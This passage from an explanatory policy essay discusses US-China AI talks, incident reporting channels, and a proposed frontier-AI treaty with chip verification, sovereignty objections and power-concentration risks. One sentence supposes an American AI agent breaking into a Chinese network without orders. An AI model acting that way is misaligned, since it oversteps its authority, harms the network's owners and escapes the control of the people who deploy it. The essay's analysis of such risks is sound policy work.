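The United States and China have so far agreed on much less than either draft would require. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

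These announcements created ways to communicate but set no limits on chips or training. They resemble the early steps in a possible sequence that Scher and colleagues describe. The two governments would first make joint declarations and open secure channels, then tell each other about their largest data centres and training runs, and only later accept limits and inspections. An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without orders. Neither country could use it to find out whether the other had a secret project, because each would choose what to report.

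The dialogue also has an advantage over a General Assembly vote because it includes the two governments whose refusal would make any agreement on frontier AI ineffective, and neither has to accept an international body's authority to take part. Trump's promise not to hold back American AI makes limits unlikely for now, but the two governments could test verification methods before they agree on what to verify.

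### Secret projects, sovereignty and concentrated power

The most practical objection to a treaty is that a government could hide a project. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips and many people, any of whom might talk. They concede that the agreement might fail, and that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and racing openly. Their argument is strongest for an agreement made soon, before governments build hidden data centres and better methods reduce the number of chips required. Gan's model of a monitored pause also supports acting early, because the cost of reliable monitoring rises as computing power grows.

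Other critics object to foreign control over a national technology. When the Assembly appointed its scientific panel, AP reported, the American representative said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies." The panel can only write reports, so inspectors with the power to stop a training run would presumably meet much stronger resistance. The drafters respond that each power would keep its veto and do its own verification with its own intelligence agencies. That might satisfy Washington and Beijing, but it offers little to India or France, which would have to open their data centres to inspectors from two rivals and obey limits they had no vote on.

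The United States would also give up its lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead that short is a weak reason to refuse a joint halt if the United States could not use it to make AI safe. A government that expects the last few months of the race to be decisive may disagree.

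The treaty could also concentrate power dangerously. It would require governments to register chips, monitor researchers and ban some kinds of research, and an authoritarian government could use the same tools against its opponents. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the alternative worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They propose control by several countries, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards.

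The comparison is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence soon. If superintelligence is decades away, or impossible with current methods, the surveillance would have protected people from very little, and the United States and China could each veto ending it.
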